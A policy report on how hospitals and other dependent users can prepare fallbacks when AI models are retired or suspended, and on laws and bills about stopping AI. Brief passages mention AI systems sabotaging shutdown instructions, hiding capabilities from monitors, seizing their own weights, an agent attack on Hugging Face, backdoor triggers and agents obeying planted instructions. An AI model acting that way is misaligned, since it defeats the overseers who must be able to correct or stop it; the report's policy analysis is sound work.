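A developer can keep an older model ready and tell customers about it, but only the customers can make their own software work with it, and most do so late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that programmers made to move away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the developer had shut down the model.

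Not all of those services had broken. Kim's coders classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live service, and some of the other projects were probably not in use at the time. Public code also includes many hobby projects, so banks and hospitals may do better, although popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. The length of notice seems to have mattered more. About 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI interface that had a year's notice. But moving off that interface meant rewriting code, which may have made its users plan ahead. A suspension may come without notice, so an unprepared service will be down until somebody fixes it.

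### What replacing a model involves

The smallest change to the invented hospital's referral tool is the name of the model. Kim found that 94% of projects had written this name into the program instead of keeping it in a setting, so a programmer had to edit the code. The typical change added six lines for an application that only sent prompts, 63 for an agent that used other software, and 693 for an application built on a fine-tuned model. These counts understate the work because they leave out checking the new model's answers, which can take a week even when editing six lines takes a minute.

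Prompts may need rewriting for a replacement model because models interpret the same instructions differently. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how their company, Tursio, moved a database search tool between OpenAI models. The old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. In one failure, the newer models misread a column called "TIMES_LATE" as being about time. More explicit prompts raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. The first move took a couple of months. Later moves, when the company had a set of 110 test questions, took a couple of weeks.

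Other evidence suggests that an old prompt is a reasonable place to start. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered another model's accuracy on a reading test by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving tuned prompts between models raised chess puzzle scores for 31 of 49 pairs of models and lowered them for 16. The hospital cannot know in advance whether moving its own prompts will improve or worsen the results.

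Connections to other software break more easily when the model changes. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service product made by their company, Verint. The product handles 5.3 million chats a month and needs answers in a fixed format, XML. Verint rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not produce XML consistently. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt solved it.

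A customer cannot take a fine-tuned model to another developer, but it can train a new one if it has kept the training examples and has the right to reuse them. Developers' terms often forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. The hospital would be safer keeping its specialists' own decisions about past letters, which it owns and which are probably better examples.

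Patient data adds legal work, because a new provider needs a contract covering where it stores the letters, how long it keeps them and whether it can train on them. Verint considered only models that had passed its checks on privacy, licensing, bias and cost. Of its five finalists, only Qwen3-32B was available in every non-US region it compared. If a hospital starts these checks only when a model is suspended, they will probably take weeks to finish.

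The tool may also need new regulatory approval. Many countries treat software that influences patients' care as a medical device, and a new model can be a large enough change to require another assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI devices seek advance approval for planned changes, along with the tests they will use. A supplier could try to include its fallback in such a plan, though the regulator might consider another company's model too big a change. Without approval, the hospital might not be allowed to use a working substitute.

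### Why average scores can mislead

A replacement model can score higher than the suspended one and still make serious new mistakes. Suppose the hospital tests a replacement on 200 old letters, and it sorts 184 correctly where the suspended model sorted 180. The replacement may have fixed 14 old mistakes and made ten new ones, and two of those new mistakes could involve patients at risk of losing their sight.

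Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this effect by giving three OpenAI models the same 900 tasks. They ran each task 50 times per model because a model can succeed once and fail the next time by chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 was reliably worse on 8.3% of those tasks. "Reliably worse" means that its chance of success fell by at least 20 percentage points and that luck was an unlikely explanation.

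The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A clerk reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so routine work would probably change less. But they compared models from a single developer, and switching to another company's model could change more. Either way, the hospital needs to compare the two models letter by letter, run each letter several times, and have a specialist review every urgent case that the new model moves to a slower class.

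The test should also cover having no model available. In some of the projects Kim studied, the software hid the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its programmer had set that as the output for errors. The referral tool should show staff the error instead.

### Comparing four fallbacks

| Fallback | Quality | Cost | Time to switch | What could disable it too? |
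|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version from the same developer | Usually close, with some tasks worse | Low: mainly testing | Minutes if tested | An order covering all the developer's models, its insolvency, or a fault at its cloud host |
| Second provider | Can be as good, but makes different mistakes | A second contract, legal review and set of tests | Minutes if practised, weeks or months if not | A shared cloud host or reseller, or a rush of other customers |
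| Locally held open-weight model | Often enough for one narrow task | Machines and staff, whether used or not | Minutes if running, months if the buyer still has to order machines | A local power cut, a flaw shared with the suspended model, or a ban on the replacement |
| Human staff | Good with unusual cases, but slower and not always consistent | Working time, including practice | Hours to days | Staff shortages, or loss of the records system |

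An older version of the suspended model is the obvious first fallback because the contract and software connections stay the same. The developer's continuity plan may already include one. An older version does not help, however, if the supervisor distrusts the developer itself.

A second provider protects against that, but writing code that supports two providers is not enough. Only 3% of the changes Kim studied were in projects whose code already went through a layer designed to make models interchangeable. These projects had less to rewrite than those adding such a layer, but they switched models about as late as the other projects because somebody still had to choose a new model and make the change. Only about 8% of the projects that named a replacement moved to another provider, so few had practice switching providers.

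Switching models mid-conversation can also lose what the user has already said. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, interrupted 750 test conversations and moved them to another provider. The second model recalled an earlier fact 99.2% of the time when the system sent it the whole conversation, but almost never when the system sent only the last message. The comparison exaggerates the usual danger, because the researchers built the weaker system to discard the history, while many applications send it with every request. The researchers also work for a company that sells this kind of switching. Still, a hospital that uses a telephone assistant to take patients' symptoms should check that a switch won't make patients repeat them.

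Running a model locally avoids relying on most outside companies, and the hospital would not need the best one available to sort letters. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) reports 1,980 tests of whether models could use other software correctly. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) failed 89% of the time. Models with 14 billion succeeded about 97% of the time, and one with 32 billion matched GPT-4.1, which made no errors. These models are old, and newer small ones are probably better. But response times varied by a factor of up to 8.2 across types of hardware, so a model that works well on a supplier's machine may be too slow on the hospital's.

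Agents need more computing power because they call the model repeatedly. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs on an organisation's own machines. A full agent task took four to 20 times as long as a single call to the same model. A computer that can sort 120 letters a day may therefore have far too little computing power to run the hospital's appointments agent.

Suppose the machine costs £60,000 and lasts four years, and maintaining it takes £30,000 of an engineer's time each year. The fallback then costs £45,000 a year. The hospital could get some of this back by using the machine to re-sort the day's letters every night. Staff would look at the letters on which the two models disagreed, and the hospital would find out quickly if the fallback had stopped working.

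Staff can continue when no model is available, provided they change how they work. Reading all 120 letters properly takes ten hours a day, which the hospital does not have. But in five hours, a specialist could check each letter for a minute, looking only for signs of urgency, and then read the 36 most worrying ones properly at five minutes each. The quick check will miss some urgent patients, so the hospital would have to return to the remaining letters as soon as possible, but this is much safer than reading half the letters in no particular order.

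Staff also lose speed and judgment at tasks they no longer do. If specialists sorted 5% of the letters by hand while the model is running, they would read 30 a week, which would take two and a half hours. This would keep them in practice and give the hospital newly sorted letters for testing its next model.

### The objections to Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and an organisation choosing a local fallback may find that one of them fits best. Verint chose one of these, Qwen3-32B, as the main replacement in its product and used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work involving files.

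The most common security objection to Chinese models is that data may reach the Chinese government. This is a serious concern with an online service run from China, but not with a copy of the model on the hospital's own computers, as long as those computers can't send the letters elsewhere. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then, for example, write insecure code. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and be sure that it has no such trigger. That is true of American models too, but a hospital may have more reason to worry if the developer answers to a government the hospital distrusts.

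Some models are also easier for outsiders to manipulate. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The centre is part of a government that competes with China in AI, and newer models may do better, but buyers can test for this weakness.

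How much these objections matter depends on what the model can do. If it only sorts letters into five classes, on a machine with no internet connection, the worst likely result is a misclassified letter, and the specialists' weekly sample would help reveal a pattern of errors. An agent that has passwords and can send messages could do much more damage. The hospital should also consider the political risk, because a government might forbid public bodies or their suppliers to use Chinese models, perhaps during the same emergency that made the main model unavailable. American and European companies also publish weights, although the models that failed Verint's format check came from OpenAI.

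Like any good fallback, an open-weight model makes it easier for a supervisor to suspend another developer's model. But if the open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

### Weights in escrow

Companies that buy essential software sometimes ask for escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. The same arrangement might seem natural for a model's weights.

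A hospital could do little with the weights alone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Holding it in memory would require at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing letters would require more. The hospital would also need the supporting software and safeguards, engineers who understand them, and security good enough to keep out thieves. If the chips and staff are not ready beforehand, the hospital will be unable to use the weights for months.

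Escrow is also unsuitable when a supervisor suspends a model for safety reasons, because releasing the weights to every customer would spread the danger the supervisor was trying to contain. Weights in escrow could still help a cloud host or bridge entity that took over after an insolvency.

Escrow makes more sense for the application in the middle of the chain. If the hospital's software supplier collapses, the hospital could get the application's source code, prompts, sorting rules and test letters from escrow and use them with any suitable model. These files are small, and an ordinary software company could run the application.

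### When everybody switches at once

Each of these plans could work for one hospital and still fail when thousands of organisations need it on the same evening. Suppose one provider handles 40% of all demand and a supervisor stops its models. The other providers handle 60% and have spare capacity equal to 15% of what they already serve. They can take on

0.15 × 60 = 9

percentage points of the missing 40, which is less than a quarter. The other 31 points have nowhere to go.

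The result is worse if customers have all chosen the same fallback. A rival that handles 25% of demand, with the same proportion to spare, can take on 3.75 points, or about a tenth of the missing demand. Contracts that promise emergency capacity may help less than they seem to, because the rival could sell the same 3.75 points to customers who together need 15, expecting their usual providers to fail one at a time. Every customer would pass its own test, but a suspension that affected all of them would leave three-quarters of their demand unserved.

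A hospital is unlikely to discover this itself, because it cannot see who else has bought the same promise. The rival may also be down, as it was on 3 September 2026.

Software that retries failed requests can make the shortage worse. In a test with 100 simultaneous conversations, Pandey and Singh found that programs retrying at fixed intervals exceeded the fallback provider's request limit and stayed locked out, because each refusal led to another attempt that used up the allowance again. They solved this by making each program wait longer after every failure and adding a random delay so that the programs did not all retry at once. A hospital's supplier can make this change with little effort, but it works best if other companies' suppliers make it too.

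If customers accepted a smaller model that needed a third of the computing power for each request, the 9 spare points could serve 27 points of demand, which would still leave 13 without service. Some work can also wait. The hospital could sort new letters during the day and leave the summaries for its own records until night.

Someone has to set priorities for the rest. If critical users make up a tenth of the stopped provider's demand, they need 4 points, which the 9 spare points more than cover. But if providers accept whoever arrives first or pays most, advertising agencies with good engineers may take the capacity before an ambulance service can sign a contract. The dependent services cannot settle the order among themselves in an evening, so a public authority would have to agree it with providers beforehand. Critical users would also have to register, sign contracts and test their connections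 before they needed them.

### What financial firms already have to do

Financial firms have the most detailed duties of this kind, and those duties increasingly matter for AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 53% of the most important AI systems at UK financial firms use AI from outside companies (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

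Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must identify alternatives, plan how to move their data and work to them, and test the plan. Their contracts must also provide for a transition period in which the old provider continues its service. A transition period is useful in an ordinary dispute but not during a suspension, so the tested alternative is the most valuable of these requirements for AI.

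British banks have had a similar duty since March 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes a planned exit from a stressed exit, which might follow a provider's sudden failure, and expects banks to plan for both in their important outsourcing contracts. It lets banks choose whether to move the work to another provider or bring it in-house, as long as the essential service continues. It regards a stressed exit as a last resort after other continuity measures have failed. A bank could easily have a good plan for leaving an AI provider over six months but be poorly prepared to lose it without warning.

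The EU's Data Act gives customers in every industry some rights to switch between cloud services, and probably covers many AI services sold online. Since September 2025, a provider can generally require no more than two months' notice and must then complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, it can no longer charge for the switch. These rights help a hospital move its records and prompts to a second provider before a suspension, but they do not entitle it to the developer's model weights. After a suspension, a switch that takes a month is too slow to keep the hospital's services running.

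### Has any AI developer been designated?

Regulators in the EU and the UK can also directly oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on. According to the latest lists available in early December 2026, neither had designated a company whose main business is developing AI models for this oversight.

The three European financial supervisory authorities named their first 19 critical providers in November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then considered how important each provider was and how easily firms could replace it. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list covers cloud companies, data centres, networks and suppliers of specialised financial technology. Linklaters' *UK designates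 four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that the number was still 19 in July 2026.

The European authorities can demand information and carry out inspections, but PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says they began this work in 2026 with only about 30 supervisors. An AI developer that is not on the list of critical providers could volunteer to be added, as any other provider can.

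The UK calls such companies critical third parties. The Treasury chooses them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee them. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were cloud businesses belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that regulators can collect information from these companies, assess their resilience and enforce rules on them. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine.

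In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for more, calling on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Its response to the July designations was milder. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed them and said the government might need to consider particular AI firms as the use of AI grew.

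The existing designations may cover some AI services indirectly. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds, so regulators could examine that access if they considered it a service the financial system depends on. They would still have no direct oversight of a separate developer whose model ran there, so they could check the data centre thoroughly but know little about the company that could withdraw a model a bank uses.

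The bank would still need its own fallback if its AI developer were designated. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers under both regimes, and the British regulators oversee only the resilience of services to the financial sector. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says that designation is not the same as authorisation. Without that distinction, customers might assume that designating an AI developer meant the government had approved its models or would never suspend them.

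### Public services after Carillion

Public bodies outside finance have a closer precedent in Carillion, a British construction and services company that collapsed in January 2018. It had about 420 public contracts for work such as cleaning hospitals, serving school meals and maintaining prisons. The government funded the official receiver, who ran the liquidation, to keep these services running while other companies took over the contracts. The National Audit Office estimated the cost to taxpayers at about £148 million. Daily services mostly continued, but work stopped on two large hospitals, which opened years late.

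The government responded by asking major suppliers for their own version of a living will. Its standard contract for critical services now provides for two kinds of planning. A service continuity plan sets out how the public body would keep the work under one contract going if the supplier or an important subcontractor became insolvent. Corporate resolution information sets out the whole group's public contracts, which of its companies carry them out, and which staff, systems and subcontractors they share. Officials need the second kind because each of Carillion's customers could see only its own contract, but the company's failure affected all of them.

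A public body could extend both documents to AI without waiting for a new law. The service plan would list every model the service uses, its fallback and the date of the last test. The group information would show how many public contracts relied on the same model. If one supplier sorted referrals for 60 hospitals, the health service would learn that a suspension would affect all 60 at once, and that their separate plans might depend on the same few replacement staff.

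The Carillion plans were designed for insolvency, which usually gives some warning. Carillion issued a serious profit warning six months before it collapsed, and officials used that time to prepare. Fable 5's users had less than five hours' warning. A hospital that wants to be ready for such short notice should require a twice-yearly test in the supplier's contract. On a day the hospital chooses, the supplier would turn off the main model and the hospital would check what happens to the letters.

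## What do laws and bills on stopping AI say about dependent users?

A hospital can require a fallback test in its contract with a supplier, but the terms of a suspension depend on the law officials use. For dependent services, the important questions are who may order a stop, whether that person must consider the effects on users, what notice users get, and how service resumes.

Four texts take different approaches. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in September 2024. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill in the US Congress. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act is already law. In Britain, a group of MPs proposed an amendment titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*.

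| Text | Who may order a stop | Effects on users | Notice to users | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer acts under its own safety plan | Developer considers disruption to critical infrastructure | None required | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary considers them when writing rules, not when issuing an order | After the order, as far as practicable | Developer must preserve the weights; no other terms |
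| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK amendment (still undecided on 3 June 2026) | A government minister | Not mentioned | None required | Incident report and fixes before a data centre restarts |

### California's disruption clause

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. According to Perez, a full shutdown covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. A hospital using a fine-tuned version on the developer's servers would therefore probably have lost access to it in a shutdown.

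The developer had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in advance. It also had to consider the risk that stopping the model "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". Perez counts this as the first proposal to address the harm that a shutdown can itself cause.

The duty was light, because a developer that thought about the disruption and then ignored it would have complied. "Critical infrastructure" would include a power grid, but perhaps not one hospital's referral tool. The clause also left the judgement to the developer, which would lose revenue by stopping and could cite its users' dependence as a reason to wait. In terms of the threshold rule, the developer had to consider *D*, the harm from stopping, but nobody had to increase *c*, the share of that harm that preparation prevents.

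### When the AI Kill Switch Act would apply

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. At least one of these incidents must already have happened, outside structured testing:

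- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

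The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the June suspension and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill's text fits neither event well. In June, officials feared that people would misuse Fable 5, and the evidence came from Amazon's testing. Fable 5 was also three days old, so it had no revenue in the previous year, although the Secretary could change the bill's definitions by rule. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

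Because of these gaps, an official who faces a danger the bill doesn't list would have to find another law, and users would then lose whatever protection the bill offers.

### What the bill offers users

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring developers to be able to stop a model producing answers, remove users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending particular accounts is the most useful of these for a dependent service such as a hospital, because the developer could cut off an attacker and leave the hospital connected.

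When writing the rules, the Secretary "shall consider" requiring graduated measures, starting with throttling and restricting capabilities. One measure is to move dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version" of the model. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

This text comes closer than the other three to requiring a fallback, but a Secretary could consider the idea and leave it out of the rules. Even if the rules included it, they would bind the developer and not the hospital, so the hospital would still have to make its own software work with the older model.

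Users get less attention in the emergency clause. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", so the Secretary has to match the order to the danger, *H*, but does not have to compare it with *D*. After a grave incident, a complete shutdown could meet this test even if nobody had asked which hospitals used the model. The clause's list of actions is not exhaustive, but it does not include a move to a backup. The Secretary could perhaps order a developer to keep an older version available, but would have no duty to.

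A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical records of what the system did. The preserved weights make it possible to restore the same model later. The developer must also tell each operator or user about the order and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable".

The notice would be helpful, but it could arrive after the model had stopped. It would not have to include a fallback or an estimate of how long the suspension would last. The invented hospital might receive no notice because the developer does not know about it, and this would probably be allowed under the word "practicable".

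Developers have a strong reason to obey the emergency clause, because breaking it could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The clause includes the duty to notify users, so a developer that stopped its model without telling them would risk the higher fine. But the bill has no penalty for stopping more than an order requires, so a developer unsure what an order covered would have good reason to cut off everyone.

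### Appeals and current status

If the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June had been an order under this bill, Anthropic would have had until the evening of Sunday 14 June to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The models would have stayed off in the meantime. The Secretary would then have had five days to decide, until 19 June at the latest, and silence would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic would also have had until 11 August to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

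The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and Perez notes that it also sets no time limit on the order or conditions for resuming service. The actual suspension lasted 18 days, and one under the bill could easily have lasted longer. Only the developer can appeal, so a hospital or a company like Legion, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would have no right under the bill to ask for reconsideration.

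In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. It may have a better chance there, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, will help set the agenda.

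### Europe's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Perez explains that these measures are binding, although the article words them as requests. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

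Article 93 does not mention dependent users. EU law generally requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so officials could hardly ignore a hospital's losses. They could restrict a model instead of withdrawing it, so that critical users keep access. But the article does not require anyone to prepare a list of those users or a fallback, so officials would have to identify them during the emergency.

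European users can also lose a model without any order from the Commission. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they cannot show that its risks are acceptable. Each developer judges this for its own model.

### Forty instruments, seven with binding stops

Only seven of the 40 laws, standards, agreements and company policies in Perez's survey contain a binding rule on stopping. They are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. California's act requires developers to revoke the licences of customers who remove the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, so it has little to do with dangerous models.

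Most of the seven laws and bills provide for suspending a service or some use of it. Perez finds that only the EU act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws provide a way to stop a system while it is running. Perez also finds that Article 93 of the EU act is the only binding provision on general-purpose models themselves.

Two of the Asian laws have provisions that could help dependent users, though neither requires a fallback. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is "good cause" not to, which a hospital might have if the shutdown would endanger its patients. Vietnam gave existing AI systems 12 months to meet its new rules, but allowed 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

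None of the 40 laws and bills fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop. If the developer turns off a model, a hospital's appointments program may keep running on another company's computers with half its bookings unfinished. The EU act specifies whom each company must inform when a high-risk system presents a risk, but it doesn't specify which company should act first or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Perez also finds that none of them settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Without such a rule, a customer cannot predict how long a suspension will last, even after the developer has fixed the fault.

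Many stops happen without a government order. Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that the system was stopped in 241 of them. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product, led to 76 of these stops, while government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. The incidents come from public reports, and most were very unlike the suspension of a leading model, so the exact proportions mean little here. Still, a right to notice that applied only to government orders would miss many cases in which users lose a service.

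### Shutting down a British data centre

The British amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment with support from several parties, and the House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026.

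That risk could be large-scale disruption to essential services, but the amendment does not require the minister to consider the disruption that the shutdown itself would cause. A single data centre might hold a dangerous model, the older version that customers would switch to, a rival's model and a hospital's patient records. Shutting it down would make all of them unavailable. The amendment also allows the minister to stop only the dangerous model, which would usually be better for users, but it does not require the minister to try this first.

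A shutdown in Britain might also fail to stop the model. If the developer could serve British customers from a data centre in Ireland, the model would stay available while other services in the British data centre went down.

The amendment is more useful on what happens after a shutdown. The minister would have to report the reasons for the shutdown to Parliament within seven days, which could help a hospital decide whether to wait or switch. Before reopening, the data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Operators would also have to regularly practise receiving and carrying out a shutdown order, though their customers would not have to take part.

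The amendment gives the operator, but not its customers, the right to go to the High Court if the minister uses the amendment's further powers, such as closing premises, to enforce these rules. The court could cancel or change the minister's requirements and order compensation.

### Should the US government be able to block a model?

American developers and campaigners disagree about whether the government should have the power to stop models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a federal centre's role be to test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, observes that the testing requirement would therefore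 be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework on 10 June, two days before the government suspended its models. The framework offers policymakers several options, so it is more tentative than the Institute for Security and Technology suggests in describing it as a system in which the government can block or reverse releases. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court for any of these measures, though temporary restrictions would be allowed if a catastrophe were imminent.

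Blocking a model before release disrupts users much less than stopping it later. No one depends on an unreleased model, so *D* is close to zero. A ban on further releases also lets a developer's existing customers keep their service. But testers will miss some dangers, and a government that can only block new models cannot stop one that shows a fault after a year of use.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes an emergency power to halt or recall a model at once. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

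The 72-hour limit would make planning easier. In the earlier example, a company loses four hours a day without its tool and needs 40 hours to move to another model. It could wait three days, lose 12 hours, and then learn whether the government was seeking a longer suspension. In June, customers had no such date for making that decision. But ARI's test for the court, like the Kill Switch Act's test for the Secretary, is based on the danger, not on how a suspension would affect users.

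Another bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could act before an incident occurred, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require the government to wait for one. The FRONTIER Act would therefore work better for responding to a dangerous jailbreak, provided the danger was grave enough to meet the bill's standard.

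### Why export controls served users badly

In June the government had no power designed for stopping an AI model, so it used export-control law, and the directive restricted access by nationality. Nationality was a poor guide to both danger and need. The directive's terms would have let an American criminal in Ohio keep using Fable 5 but cut off a hospital in Toronto. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so everyone lost access. An order against particular accounts or uses would have been easier to carry out.

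A licence requirement does not by itself oblige anyone to warn customers, keep an older model running or set a review date. Older Claude models stayed available in June because the directive named only two models, not because officials had to preserve a fallback for users. Licensing helped return Mythos 5 to approved organisations, but it would not have worked for Fable 5's public users.

Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of export law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects more broadly that the administration turned a voluntary system of cooperation into something close to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Perez notes that it recommends controls and audits but contains nothing about halting a system.

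The Kill Switch Act would leave the Commerce Department's export power in place, because it amends only the Homeland Security Act. If another jailbreak alarmed officials before any of the bill's listed incidents occurred, the department could send the same kind of letter again, and users would have no more right to notice or a fallback than they had in June.

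## How could rules protect users without shielding the developer?

Most laws and bills on stopping AI either don't address dependent users or require officials to consider them without specifying how users should affect the decision. More specific rules could reduce the harm a suspension does to users without protecting the developer from suspension. The table sets out eight such rules and how each would change the incentives of the supervisor, the developer and the users.

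| Rule | Supervisor | Developer | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence affects how a model stops, never whether | Cannot cite users as a reason to leave it on | Gains time, at most, from being hard to replace | Know the stop will come, so have reason to prepare |
| Separate bodies judge danger and manage continuity | Takes less blame for disruption, so may act too readily | Has to persuade two bodies | Have officials who work on their behalf |
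| Triggers fixed in advance | Has to explain inaction | Knows the limits, and may aim just below them | Can judge how likely a stop is |
| Exemptions that expire | Has to act to extend one, not to end it | Loses exempt customers too unless it fixes the fault | Have to move before the deadline |
| Plan approval before critical use | Can refuse while few users depend on the model | Prepares early to win these customers | Wait longer for new models |
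| Penalties for failed drills | Learns what a stop would cost | Improves its plan, or tries to make the drill easy | Discover faults in their own fallbacks |
| Charges that rise with dependence | Gets a running measure of dependence | Pays less if its users have fallbacks | May pay more if they have none |
| Compensation for users | Hesitates more if the state pays | Resists stops more if it pays | Take less care unless payment depends on preparation |

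### Letting dependence decide how, but not whether

Under this rule, the supervisor considers only the danger when deciding whether to stop a model. Users' needs then affect the timing, the fallback and any temporary exemptions. Similarly, Perez would let officials issue emergency orders only to avert serious, imminent harm, and would require them to limit the disruption to other users.

The rule differs from the threshold model, which compares the danger with the harm that remains after users have prepared. A supervisor who followed the rule would sometimes stop a model even when stopping it did more harm than leaving it on. That will happen rarely if users have tested fallbacks and often if they don't, so the rule is acceptable only alongside the others.

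An immediate suspension is hardest to defend when it would cause deaths. Suppose a flaw in a model helps attackers and causes an expected 0.5 deaths a day. Five ambulance services use the same model to rank emergency calls, and they need three days to bring in enough staff to work without it. Suspending the model at once would cause an expected six deaths over those three days, while leaving it running would cause an expected 1.5.

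Stopping the model immediately for everyone would lead to six deaths. Leaving it on for everyone would lead to 1.5 deaths over the three days, but 15 over a month. If the ambulance services account for 2% of the danger, stopping the model for everyone else and giving the ambulance services three more days would lead to 0.03 deaths. The rule would still be enforced, because the model would stop for them on the fourth day. The same would be true if all the danger arose inside the ambulance services, for example because the model misjudges urgent calls, and waiting three days would then lead to 1.5 deaths instead of six.

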